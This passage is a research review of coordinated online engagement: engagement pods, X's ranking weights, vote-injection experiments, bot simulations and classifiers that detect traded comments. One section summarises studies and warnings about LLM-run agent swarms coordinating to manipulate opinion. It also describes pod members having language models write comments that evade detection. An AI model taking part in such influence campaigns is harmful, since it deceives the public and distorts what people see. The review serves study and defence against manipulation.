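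JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the August code, explains that these weights multiply predictions about one viewer, and that the sum doesn't count the likes a post already has. The weights therefore don't imply that ten friends who like a post help it as much as one who replies. A popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes made the same mistake, by dividing the weight of a report (-234) by that of a like (0.5) and ignoring the minus sign. Likes from forty friends help the post only if they change what the model predicts for other people, or which posts it considers in the first place.

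Some of the surrounding code does respond to likes. On Mick's reading, early likes help decide which new posts from smaller accounts X tries out on strangers. In the August code, the reply weight rose to 20 for an original post when the viewer and the author followed each other, while a post from an account the viewer did not follow lost a quarter of its score. Group members who follow one another should therefore reach each other more easily than they reach strangers. X has also created a label for posts that push people to reply. According to the label's description, predicted replies to such posts don't count, though Mick could not find the final switch in the public code.

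*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* objects to the additive rule itself, because enough predicted likes can always make up for a lack of predicted replies. It proposes rules under which likes add little unless predicted replies are also high, on the grounds that writing a reply takes more thought than tapping a button. Such rules might weaken a group that only likes posts, but they would do less against pods that require members to comment.

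Estimates of a group's gain based on the published code also have to allow for missing parts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 release, some 615,000 lines, from the finished timeline back to the source of each decision. They found 13 points at which the code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The August 2026 release is more detailed and includes the weights, according to the TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Even an accurate reading of the code goes out of date quickly. Mick lists five different values that the penalty on a predicted "not interested" took between August and December.

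### Direct and indirect gains

When members of a group like a post, they raise its like count and may also bring it to people outside the group. *Influencer Cartels* (Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar, 2026) separates one direct effect from two indirect ones. The direct effect is the members' own likes and comments. Indirectly, this engagement gives the post more exposure on Instagram, which brings further engagement from strangers. Instagram is also more likely to show people a post that someone they follow has liked or commented on, so each member exposes the post to their own followers.

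A hypothetical pod of 40 people illustrates the difference between these effects. If every member likes a post, the direct effect is 40 likes, with no estimation needed. If each member also has 2,000 followers, with no overlap, and Instagram shows the post to 1 per cent of them, the post gains 800 extra viewers. If one in twenty of those viewers likes it, it gains 40 extra likes.

The wider recommendation is much harder to quantify. Suppose each like, including those that follow from it, leads through the ranking to an average of 0.2 further likes. The 80 likes then become 100. If the average is 0.9, they become 800. The same pod can therefore be a minor nuisance or a serious distortion, depending on an average that its members cannot see and that probably differs from post to post.

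Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar could observe the direct effect in records of real groups, but say that their data cannot establish any causal effect beyond it. Influencers' posts got more engagement after they joined a group, which could be due to indirect effects or because people tended to join just as they started to take their accounts more seriously. Randomised studies, in which researchers add votes to some posts and not others, are better suited to separating these explanations.

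### Why a cartel forms and why it overshoots

Advertisers pay influencers to promote products to their followers on social media. Many advertisers base the price on past engagement, which gives influencers a reason to work together to inflate their engagement. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar call groups that do this cartels, and ask who gains and loses from them.

Their model places influencers around a circle of topics. Neighbours post about nearly the same thing, and people on opposite sides have nothing in common. The model pairs each influencer at random with another, and she decides whether to engage with that person's post. If she does, all her followers see it. Each follower gets a benefit equal to the cosine of the angle between the two topics, but seeing the post also uses up attention, which the model counts as a loss equal to the sine. At 0 degrees the benefit is 1 and the loss is 0. At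 45 degrees they cancel out. At 90 degrees the benefit is 0 and the loss is 1, and beyond that the loss stays at 1 while the benefit turns negative.

Without a cartel, people engage too little. The influencer considers how much of her followers' attention a post would take, because bored followers leave. But she receives only a fraction γ (gamma) of the benefit, and the rest goes to the person whose post she promoted. She engages only if γ times the cosine exceeds the sine, so her limit is the angle whose tangent is γ. If γ is one half, she stops at about 27 degrees, although her followers would have enjoyed posts up to 45 degrees away. This is a free-rider problem, because everyone wants their own posts promoted but has too little reason to promote other people's.

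A cartel corrects this shortage by making engagement mutual. A member gives away part of the benefit each time she promotes someone, but she gets the same back from other members, along with advertising income. The best limit for the members is the angle whose tangent is 1 + Rv, where R is the number of followers and v is the surplus from each sale. The best limit for everyone, including followers and advertisers, is the angle whose tangent is 1 + Rv/(R + 1). When v is zero, both limits are 45 degrees, so a cartel with no advertising to sell would correct the shortage exactly.

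Once there is advertising money, the cartel has its members engage more than is best for everyone, because it counts all the income that extra engagement brings them but leaves out most of the harm to their followers. With γ = 1/2, R = 2 and v = 1/2, an influencer on her own stops at 27 degrees, the best limit for everyone is 53, and the cartel chooses 63. Because topics are spread evenly around the circle, these limits correspond to engaging with about 15, 30 and 35 per cent of the people she meets.

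The overshoot is mild so far because advertisers in the model know how the cartel works and pay accordingly. In the next version, most engagement is natural, each cartel is small, and advertisers know roughly how common cartels are but cannot tell which likes came from one, so they pay the same average price for all engagement. A cartel can then add worthless engagement without lowering the price it receives. Once that price reaches 2 in the model's units, the cartel's best policy is to drop all limits on topic and have members engage with everybody. A price of 2 just covers the worst match on the circle, where the benefit is −1 and the cost is 1.

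Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar call this a general cartel. Its topic match averages zero around the whole circle, so followers get nothing in return for their attention. Influencers outside the cartels lose because the average price falls. Cartel members would prefer fewer cartels, even though each cartel does best by continuing to operate. In the basic version of the model, advertisers break even because competition pushes the price down to what an average like is worth. If advertisers have enough bargaining power to keep some of the surplus normally, they lose too.

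A cartel that admits only people with closely related topics can have the opposite effect. For example, vegans see recipes they might cook, and a maker of vegan burgers reaches people who might buy them at a price that reflects real attention. This is an unusual defence of a practice most platforms forbid, and it depends on the quality of the audience. The benefits do not extend to a rival whose post a reader would have preferred.

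The main argument requires only that promotion benefits someone else and that buyers can't distinguish good engagement from bad. The sines and cosines are a convenience. A bigger limitation is that an outsider's post does not sink in the model when a cartel's post rises, so the model probably understates the harm on a front page with a fixed number of places. The model also assumes that members obey the rules, which is reasonable for the Telegram groups in the paper's data, where software enforces the rules, but less so for a group of friends.

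The model fits political groups only loosely. Read literally, it would treat them as harmless because they have no advertising to sell, even though members who value reach for its own sake have a similar reason to overshoot. It also doesn't cover burying an opponent's link.

### Simulating a manipulated network

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) simulates how content spreads from a group to the people around it, which the cartel model cannot show because it has no network. The simulation has up to 10,000 accounts joined by follower links, with the popular hubs and tight clusters of friends found in real networks. Some accounts are ordinary users, and a hostile organiser controls the rest, which are called bots in the paper.

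At each step the simulation picks an account, which either posts something new or reshares an item from its feed. Every feed has a fixed length, to represent limited attention. Each item has a quality (how good it is) and a fitness (how likely people are to share it). For ordinary users' posts the two are equal. Bots' posts have zero quality, but the researchers can raise their fitness to represent clickbait or false news that people find hard to resist. Users cannot see quality, so they choose what to reshare by fitness.

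Lou and colleagues compared three tactics: infiltration (getting more users to follow the bots), deception (making the bots' posts more attractive) and targeting (seeking out users with many followers). Infiltration did the most damage. Average quality fell abruptly once users followed 1 per cent or more of the bots, and above that point it hardly mattered how attractive the bots' posts were. In a network of 10,000 people, 1 per cent is only about a hundred followers per bot.

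When infiltration was low, bots that targeted popular accounts did slightly more harm than bots that chose followers at random. Above the 1 per cent threshold they did less harm, because once the popular accounts' feeds were full of junk, adding more made them no worse, and the bots had left many less popular users alone.

The team later developed the model into SimSoM. In *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues ran it on a follower network taken from real data. They also tested flooding, in which the controlled accounts post in large volumes. In *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*, an article for general readers in Kiowa County Press, the researchers report that infiltration reduced average quality by more than 50 per cent. Adding a flood of appealing but low-quality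 posts raised the loss to 70 per cent.

These are percentages of a score inside the simulation, and they do not mean that a real campaign would make half of anyone's feed worthless. Lou and colleagues compared their model with observations. With bots present, the model reproduced a pattern on Facebook and Twitter in which articles from good and bad sources were about equally likely to go viral. It also matched Twitter data in which human sharing of dubious articles grew faster than bot sharing. This makes the model more plausible, but other mechanisms could produce the same patterns. The same team had earlier explained the Facebook pattern without any bots, but retracted that paper after finding an error in its analysis.

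The 2019 model does not depend on software running the controlled accounts. An organised group of real users who all reshared the same poor content would have the same effect, and would start with an advantage because their friends and colleagues already follow them. The model does not cover groups that promote accurate or useful posts, because it gives everything the organiser spreads a quality of zero.

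The 2019 version also puts new items at the top of each follower's feed and has no like button. It therefore covers the exposure of members' followers but leaves out recommendation to a wider audience, which pods usually seek. A pod with few followers might look harmless in such a model but do rather well on a platform that recommends posts to strangers.

### Language-model agents and the warnings about swarms

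The accounts in SimSoM follow simple rules, but newer simulations use agents run by large language models, which can read posts, write replies and decide what to do next. *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2024) connects such agents to a server running Mastodon, an open-source social network. It extends Concordia, a framework for simulating everyday offline life, so that the agents can also use social media. In a demonstration, the researchers tracked the agents' political positions during a simulated election and found that partisan manipulation could change the result.

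That experiment was about persuasion, while *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined coordination. It placed agents with a campaign to promote among agents representing ordinary users, and varied how organised the campaigners were. At the lowest level, the campaigners only shared a goal. At the next, they also knew who their teammates were, and at the highest they discussed strategy and voted on it. As organisation increased, they amplified one another's posts in closer synchrony, and their messages became more alike. Telling the agents only who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them deliberate.

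The last result suggests that groups of real users might coordinate quite well without detailed instructions, so investigators looking for a plan in a group's messages might not find much of one. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about influence campaigns, and an agent assigned to one may imitate that text. Real members may also coordinate less well than agents, because they have jobs, get bored and, as the Digg Patriots found, struggle to stop themselves commenting on posts they hate. The agents representing the public are limited in a similar way, since they may not react to propaganda as people would.

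*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, by a different group of researchers, warns about what such agents could do outside a simulation. A swarm here is a large set of AI-run accounts that work together and adapt as they go. The paper forecasts fabricated grassroots consensus, mass harassment, attempts to discourage or mobilise small groups of voters, and a loss of trust in institutions. It calls for platforms to run permanent swarm detection and pre-election stress tests, for AI developers to test how persuasive their models are, and for an AI Influence Observatory backed by the United Nations.

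Stuff (2026) published a similar warning by a researcher whose team had simulated tactics for influencing an online community. Infiltration was by far the most effective tactic in that study too. He argues that AI agents could make it even more effective because they can write varied and credible posts, tailor messages to individuals and react to the likes and views they receive. The simulation supports his claim that controlled accounts do the most damage once a community follows them. It cannot test whether AI agents could win and keep those followers on a real platform, because it simply sets the level of infiltration. That part of his argument is a forecast, though a reasonable one, since writing believable posts used to take a paid staff.

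Swarms consist of fake accounts, but groups of real users can use the same technology. A pod member can have a language model write the comments she has agreed to post, as some LinkedIn users do. These comments come from a real account under a real agreement but don't express anyone's opinion.

A live platform would also respond to either kind of campaign, for example by changing its weights, limiting an account's reach or labelling a post, and organisers would then try something else. Ordinary users also mute people who promote too much, or leave. A simulation includes these responses only if its designers write them in, and the size of the effect can depend heavily on how they do so. Models are more useful for comparing tactics under the same assumptions and for finding which unknown number matters most. In the invented pod of 40, that number was how many further likes each like brings,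 and measuring it requires an experiment on real posts.

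## Experiments on early likes and votes

To measure how many further likes each like brings, researchers add votes to some posts, chosen at random, and compare them with posts that got no added votes. The two groups are alike on average except for the added votes, so a later difference between them is probably due to those votes. A platform's ordinary records can't isolate this effect, because a good post attracts both early and late likes, whether or not the early ones influenced anybody.

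### The Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) started this line of research with an experiment in which they added no votes themselves. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* describes a website where 14,341 people, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned this second group to eight "worlds", each of which kept its own download counts, starting from zero.

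Downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds, where visitors could see download counts, than among visitors who could not see them. The most popular songs differed from world to world, even though every world had the same songs and similar visitors. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

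The researchers ran the experiment in two versions. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a new random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors who saw the download counts also saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues treat the column as a stronger signal of what other people liked. But people also notice the top of a list more, so either effect, or both, could explain the result.

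### One added vote

In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published an experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave comments one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32 per cent more likely to up-vote it, and such comments ended with scores 25 per cent higher on average. Down-votes made no lasting difference on average.

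An early up-vote could raise the score by attracting more generous voters or by changing the same voters' opinions. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers could follow individual users over time. They found little sign that different types of people had voted, but the share of up-votes rose within groups of users. Changed opinions therefore seem to explain at least part of the effect.

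The experiments on Reddit were similar, but Reddit used the votes in its ranking. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reported the results for posts, and *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) added comments. From September 2013 to January 2014, a program picked the newest post on Reddit every two minutes and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing. It checked the score four days later, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. They collected 93,019 posts this way, and 96,486 comments with a second program.

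| Outcome after four days | One added up-vote | One added down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| Posts: average score | Up 11.02% | Down 5.15% |
| Posts: median score | Still 2 | Down from 2 to 1 |
| Posts: chance of reaching 2,000 points | Up 24.6% | No clear change |
| Comments: average score | No significant change | Down 37.4% |
| Comments: chance of reaching 2,000 points | Very little change | Down 46.6% |

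The up-voted posts averaged just over 32 points, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, so one vote brought in about three more. In the invented pod's terms, that is roughly 0.76 further likes for each like, near the high end of the range considered there. But the median post finished with 2 points whether or not it got the extra up-vote, and most of the gain went to posts that did well. Few posts reach 2,000 points, so the 24.6 per cent figure presumably rests on a small number of posts. Up-voted posts still scored higher when the researchers excluded the top 1 per cent of posts.

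One vote could matter this much partly because so few people vote. Glenski and colleagues estimate that only 0.25 per cent of Reddit's daily visitors voted, so one added vote equalled what about 400 visitors would normally supply. In Reddit's old formula, going from one point to two also raised a post's ranking as much as posting it about 3 hours and 45 minutes later. That may explain why, to the researchers' surprise, a vote cast an hour after posting raised a post's average score about as much as an immediate one. For comments, delay weakened the effect.

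The results for comments are less reliable. The program was supposed to choose each treatment equally often, but 35,704 comments got an up-vote, 31,830 got a down-vote and 28,952 got neither. Chance would almost never produce gaps that large, so either the assignment was faulty or comments dropped out of the data unevenly. The 2016 paper also gives a total of 128,316 comments, which is the sum you get by counting the down-voted ones twice. The 37 per cent fall is so large that the effect is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful.

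### Why up-votes and down-votes differ

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor found that a down-vote led some readers to down-vote the comment too, while others thought it unfair and up-voted the comment to correct it. These two effects cancelled out. Readers did not correct up-votes in the same way. The site's users also tended to up-vote in general, so drawing attention to a comment usually helped it.

On Reddit, down-votes did lower scores. Glenski and Weninger suggest that the results may differ because the two sites displayed comments differently. The site in the 2013 experiment ordered comments by time, so a down-voted comment kept its place and readers could still see it and vote it up. Reddit ordered comments by their votes and showed only the top 200 by default. In a long thread, one down-vote could hide a comment from nearly everyone who might have corrected its score. They did not record where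 each comment stood in its thread, so they could not test this explanation, but it fits both sets of results.

It also fits the Digg Patriots' belief about burying links quickly. A group that hides a link does not have to persuade anyone that it is bad. But down-votes on Reddit posts did not reduce the chance of a very high score, which suggests that one opponent could not stop a post that many people liked.

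### Social proof and algorithmic exposure

A like can influence strangers in two ways. They may see the number of likes and take it as a sign that the post is good, which psychologists call social proof. The ranking system may also use the like to show the post to more people or place it higher, which is algorithmic exposure. If a platform hid like counts to weaken organised groups, it would reduce social proof but would not change how likes affect ranking.

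The Music Lab's random grid isolated the effect of social proof because a song's position did not depend on its downloads. The 2013 comment experiment also isolated it because the site sorted comments by time. The Reddit experiments combined the effects of social proof and exposure. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain for posts to exposure. They reason that most votes on Reddit are up-votes, so a post that more people see will usually rise.

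Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, separated the effect of a story's appeal from the effect of its position in a list. They showed lists of 100 science stories to people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to vote for the ones they found interesting. Some people saw the stories in random order without vote counts. The researchers used these people's votes to estimate each story's appeal (the chance that someone who looks at it votes for it) and each position's visibility (the chance that someone looks there). Multiplying the two gives the chance of a vote. The top position got about five times as much attention as the middle. If every visitor looked at the top position, a story that appeals to one viewer in five would get votes from 20 per cent of visitors there and 4 per cent in the middle.

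Hogg and Lerman then compared these estimates with results from lists that did show vote counts. After allowing for position and content, the counts had about half as much effect on votes as either factor. Visitors who saw the counts opened fewer stories but voted for 66 per cent of those they opened, compared with 50 per cent for visitors who did not see the counts.

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed and asked them to choose one to three of the ten posts to read. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through all ten positions and hid vote and comment counts from some participants. People chose the top post about 36 per cent of the time and a post in the lower half about 23 per cent of the time. Only 27 of the 585 said position had influenced them.

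Showing the counts had no significant effect on what people chose, but counts may still matter. The estimate was a 14 per cent rise in the odds of choosing a post, with a plausible range from a 23 per cent fall to a 63 per cent rise. Every post was also already popular. People learn little about a post from whether it has 20,000 votes or 30,000, but they might learn much more from whether it has no likes or forty.

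In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) tested the effect of visible comments on about a million Facebook users in the United States. They ran advertisements for a racial justice organisation, Color of Change, and randomly varied whether people saw no comments, two supportive ones, two opposing ones or one of each. They showed each advertisement to a person at most once, hid new comments, and set Facebook's system to aim for reach instead of engagement. These precautions left the ranking system little chance to favour the versions that did well.

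Comments of any kind raised total engagement by 13 per cent, from about 50 actions per 10,000 people to 56 or 57. Supportive comments made people more likely to open the post but had little effect on reactions, comments and shares, which opposing comments raised by about 43 per cent. If this holds more widely, two friendly comments from pod members do little to win over strangers, and comments help a pod mainly through the ranking. The Digg Patriots may also have been right not to argue under liberal posts, because opposing comments could have increased engagement with those posts even apart from the ranking. The extra engagement did not reflect support, however, and in a separate survey experiment opposing comments reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2 per cent.

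*Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers gave new questions no up-votes, one or two, and the final sample had 22,856 questions. After four weeks, the up-voted questions had about 12 more views than the control average of 75. Among questions that had no answer at the start, an up-vote raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points. Writing an answer takes much more effort than copying somebody's vote, so the additional answers are better evidence of genuine engagement than a higher score.

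The votes also made the people who had asked the questions 6.3 per cent more likely to ask another within four weeks and 12.9 per cent more likely to answer someone else's. Wachs and colleagues estimate that greater visibility, which brought in answers, accounts for at most a fifth of the effect on asking and perhaps two-thirds of the effect on answering. They attribute the rest to the vote itself, including the notification and the reputation points attached to it. Members of organised groups who can count on likes may therefore post more, an effect that the models in the previous section leave out.

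Other researchers have begun to re-rank live feeds with browser extensions. Chan and colleagues describe one project that let people reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom, and another that reduced exposure to anti-democratic content and partisan hostility. These projects change which posts people see but add no votes, so they don't test whether early votes attract more votes. Together, the recent experiments support the older finding that position matters, but cast doubt on the idea that a few visible signs of approval are enough to win people over.

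### From one vote to dozens

An organised group may give a post forty likes and twenty comments within minutes, far more than any of these experiments added. The effect can't be estimated by multiplying 11 per cent by forty, because later votes probably add less than the first, as they did in Reddit's formula. Wachs and colleagues cite work by Arnout van de Rijt and others on crowdfunding, ratings and petition sites, which found that a small early success led to more success but that larger early successes brought diminishing returns. In their own experiment, a second up-vote had no detectable effect, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. However, Glenski and Weninger cite an experiment by Ward Hanson and Daniel Putler that inflated download counters for software, in which the programs whose counters were raised the most also gained the most.

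There is less evidence on large injections of votes. *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting* (Carman, Koerber and colleagues, 2018) studied the practice on Reddit. Vice reported on a different project, with funding from Radio Free Asia, that used dozens of fake accounts. Its researchers easily got posts to the front page of r/netsec, a forum about computer security, but had less success on the much busier r/worldnews, where they could still push a post from 70 points down to 30. The project had no randomised control group, and the 40-point drop may consist largely of the researchers' own votes. It is therefore better evidence that a group can move a post in a quiet forum than that other users then vote the same way.

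Unlike an anonymous vote, a like from a real user can reach that user's own followers. Earlier experiments cited by Donati and Song found that people engage more with an advertisement when they can see which friends liked it. Groups also choose what to promote, while the experiments selected posts at random, including many that nobody would have wanted to read. A group that picks promising posts could therefore get a larger effect than the experiments' average, while a pod that has to like everything its members post could get a smaller one.

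The ranking systems have also changed. Reddit's 2013 formula counted votes directly, unlike X's weighted sum, and no experiment described here measures how much an added like helps on X. Before-and-after comparisons of pod users involve realistic numbers of likes but lack random assignment, and tests using purchased engagement mostly measure whether a platform removes it.

### When a push lasts

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts used their music site again to test whether false popularity could sustain itself. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular, and let 12,207 people listen and download. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The inverted ranking did not last across the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered.

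Films were much harder to manipulate. For *Culling the herd* (2016), researchers changed the number of likes shown for films on a real video-on-demand service, where customers had to pay to watch. The false numbers influenced customers at first, but the films that researchers had moved up or down soon returned to roughly their original positions, probably because customers already knew something about them or could easily find out. Visitors to the music site didn't know the bands, so they had almost no information except the download counts.

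Van de Rijt argues in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that an inferior option's early lead usually shrinks, as long as enough people still judge for themselves. This takes time, and posts may not stay on a front page long enough for it to happen. A song can recover over thousands of visits, but a news post that goes unnoticed on its first day rarely finds its audience later. The correction also can't happen if the better post is ranked too low for anyone to see.

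The experiments suggest that a single early vote raises a post's final score by roughly 10 to 25 per cent on average, with most of the gain going to a minority of posts. The gain is likely to be larger where votes are scarce, the ranking counts them directly and readers have little else to judge by. It should fade sooner in a busy forum or for something people already have opinions about. Forty votes would probably have more effect than one, but not forty times more, and no randomised experiment on a current platform has measured the difference.

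## Inside groups that trade engagement

No experiment has added as many likes to a post as an organised group does, but researchers have collected records from engagement pods, whose members trade likes and comments every day. Many pods recruit strangers and post their rules for newcomers to read, so they are much easier to study than a private political list like the Digg Patriots'. The records show in detail how the trading works and what kind of engagement it produces, but it is harder to establish what members gain.

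### How a pod works

For *The Pod People*, Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020) searched Google for Instagram pods, as a curious user would. The blogs and forums they found led them mainly to Telegram, a messaging service, where they collected 1.8 million Instagram posts that members had submitted to pods. Their figures cover 432 pods and 111,455 Instagram users.

Telegram suited the organisers because it did not limit group size and let them use bots to run groups. Instagram's group chats held at most 50 people, and administrators vetted newcomers by hand. Facebook hosted some pods but kept removing them. In *Facebook Removes 10 Instagram Algorithm-Gaming Groups* (BuzzFeed News, 2018), Kantrowitz reported that the ten groups Facebook had removed had hundreds of thousands of members and did not try to disguise their purpose.

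A new member of the chat must engage with a set number of posts, in the way the rules specify, before she may submit a link to her own. In the nine Telegram pods that Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar studied, members generally had to like and comment on the five posts submitted just before theirs. Someone who submitted the tenth link of the day therefore had to engage with links 5 to 9, and the people who submitted links 11 to 15 had to engage with hers. Because this order balances what members give and receive, nobody has to track who owes whom. A bot checks whether members have done their share and may remove those who have not.

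Under such a rule, a member of a busy pod gets her engagement back much sooner. The median pod in the larger dataset had 156 members and about seven messages a day. If every message were a link, five more links would take about 17 hours to arrive in that pod, but only five minutes in the busiest one, which averaged 1,456 messages a day. Members seem to have cared about speed, since the median delay between posting on Instagram and submitting the link was one minute. This may help explain why the 25 pods with the most members accounted for 54 per cent of the posts.

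Membership was often casual. The median user took part in two pods and sent three messages to each, although one user took part in 96. In half the pods, less than about ten months passed between the first and last messages, but some were still active when the researchers collected the data. Pods were easy to join because anyone could find lists of them through Google.

Many pods also regulate what members write in comments. Digiday, a trade publication, described rules requiring at least four or five words and banning bare emojis and stock phrases such as "love it". Cotter (2019), in *Playing the visibility game*, found that members set minimum lengths so that Instagram's algorithms would classify the comments as genuine.

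Pod members trade engagement by hand, from their own accounts. A platform can fight a collusion network by limiting the service's access to users' accounts or blocking the service's computers. Weerasinghe and colleagues point out that these defences don't work against pods, because pods don't rely on an intermediary service.

### Telling traded comments from ordinary ones

Weerasinghe and colleagues expected traded comments to differ from ordinary ones in timing and wording. To test this, they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on about 70 measurements of each post. The simplest were the numbers of likes and comments and the ratio between them. Others described timing, such as the share of comments that arrived in each of the first 24 hours and how long it took for a full day to pass without a new comment. The timing measurements cover only comments because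 the researchers could not see when people had liked a post.

The largest set of measurements used by the classifier described the wording of comments. Two statistical methods grouped the words into topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur together. The classifier used each topic's weight in a post's comments, along with measures of how varied the comments were.

The researchers compared the podded posts with matched posts from randomly chosen Instagram accounts, so that the classifier could not succeed merely by picking out popular accounts. The best version reached an AUC of 0.91 for pods that traded only likes and 0.94 for pods that traded likes and comments. For the second type, it caught 87 per cent of the podded posts and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the ordinary ones. At that rate, most flagged posts would be false alarms on a platform where podded posts are rare. In a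 further test on another 5,000 posts from pods that traded both, it caught 91 per cent.

Generic praise was the best clue that a pod had boosted a post. Words such as "great", "nice", "love" and "shot" (as in "great shot") suit almost any photograph, and pod members who must comment on several strangers' posts have little else to say. Podded posts also tended to attract several different kinds of generic praise, while comments that read like conversation pointed to an ordinary post. For pods that traded only likes, the wording of comments helped less, and the classifier relied more on high engagement counts and an unusual ratio of comments to likes.

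Groups that demand specific comments are harder to spot because their rules discourage the generic praise that helps identify other pods. The researchers examined 20 of the classifier's mistakes and found that the podded posts it missed had attracted little such praise. Many came from pods that required comments to relate to the caption or reach a certain length. The paper once calls these posts false positives, but they came from pods, so they must be false negatives. Members can meet such rules with little effort by having a language model write their comments, so a classifier trained on how pods behaved in 2020 would probably do worse now.

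The pods that Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar studied required "meaningful" comments, and members complied. In pods open to any topic, their comments averaged 4.8 words, compared with 4.6 for outsiders' comments on the same posts. Members' comments also matched the posted photographs slightly better, according to a model that compares text with images.

### Who is doing the commenting

Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar looked at who wrote the comments rather than what they said. In their model of pods as cartels, engagement has value for an advertiser when it comes from people who share the poster's interests. To measure this, they downloaded the histories of nine pods run by the same organiser in July 2020. Three were topic cartels, for people who posted about fitness and health, fashion and beauty, or travel and food. The other six were general cartels, which accepted any topic but required a minimum number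 of followers, ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 depending on the pod.

Because of the five-post rule, the researchers could work out from the order of the links which members had to comment on which posts, so they did not have to infer which engagement was traded. They matched about 221,000 posts to 21,068 Instagram users. The main analysis covers 8,507 of these users, because many posts and accounts had disappeared or become private by 2024, when the researchers looked for the outside comments.

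The researchers compared users' interests with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces from text or images so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. A language model turned the hashtags of each post into 768 numbers, and the researchers averaged these lists over about 100 posts per user. They compared two users by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Someone who tags posts "plantbased" should score as similar to someone who tags them "veganrecipes", even though the two share no hashtag. The researchers also used a second model, which handles both photographs and text, to compare a single post from each user.

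For each member's first podded post, the researchers measured how similar its author was to three kinds of people: members who had to comment, an outsider who commented without having to, and outsiders picked at random from the data. The table shows the average similarity based on hashtags.

| Compared with the author | Posts in general cartels | Posts in topic cartels |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who commented | 0.574 | 0.585 |
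| Pod member who had to comment | 0.516 | 0.562 |
| Random user | 0.503 | 0.509 |

Members of general cartels were only slightly more similar to the author than randomly chosen users were. On a scale where a random user scores 0 per cent and an outsider who chose to comment scores 100 per cent, general cartels score 18 per cent and topic cartels 70 per cent. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar repeated the calculation with photographs and with posts that members had submitted to both kinds of cartel. They conclude that an advertiser who pays the ordinary price for traded engagement gets 3–18 per cent of the value from general cartels and 60–85 per cent from topic cartels.

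Posts submitted to both kinds of pod provide the cleanest comparison, because both sets of commenters were responding to the same post. Only 488 authors submitted posts to both, but members of topic pods were again clearly the better match. This is consistent with a simpler measure, the share of a commenter's own content that was on the author's main topic. That share was about 42 per cent for outsiders who commented on posts in general pods, but only 22 per cent for the pod members.

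The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. When the researchers used a random sample of each person's posts, or everything posted from 2017 to 2020, the same calculation gave 29–58 per cent for general cartels and 84 per cent or more for topic cartels. They measured value by similarity of interests, not by sales. The calculation also assumes that a random user is worth nothing to an advertiser, which is reasonable for vegan burgers but too low for toothpaste. However, some of the "outsiders" may have belonged to pods that the researchers did not see, which would make traded engagement look better than it is.

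Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar want platforms to close general cartels. They also want regulators who ban the sale of fake engagement to ban trading engagement for engagement. Their results support the first proposal fairly well. The second would also apply to topic cartels, which could benefit everyone involved, according to their own model.

### What members gain

Members trade comments in pods to reach people outside them. Weerasinghe and colleagues tried to measure this wider effect using posts that members did not submit to a pod. For each user, they compared the average number of comments on posts made before the first podded post with the average on later posts that the classifier labelled as not podded, giving more weight to posts labelled with higher confidence. They began with 800 users and dropped 283 who had fewer than five suitable posts on either side of the first podded post, leaving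 517.

Of these users, 70 per cent got at least twice as many comments on posts that apparently had not gone through a pod as they had before joining. The average increase was fivefold. Users who put a larger share of their posts through pods saw larger increases, even after the researchers allowed for pod size, number of posts and Instagram's general growth. Rachel Greenstadt, one of the researchers, said in NYU Tandon's *Researchers use machine learning to unearth underground Instagram “pods”* that the rise in real engagement was among the most surprising findings.

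The paper concludes that pods work, but it also states that it had no randomised experiment. People may join a pod in the same month that they buy a better camera and start replying to their followers, so they might have received more comments anyway. Controlling for the number of posts doesn't solve this, because that number doesn't measure how good the posts were or how hard the person was working to promote them.

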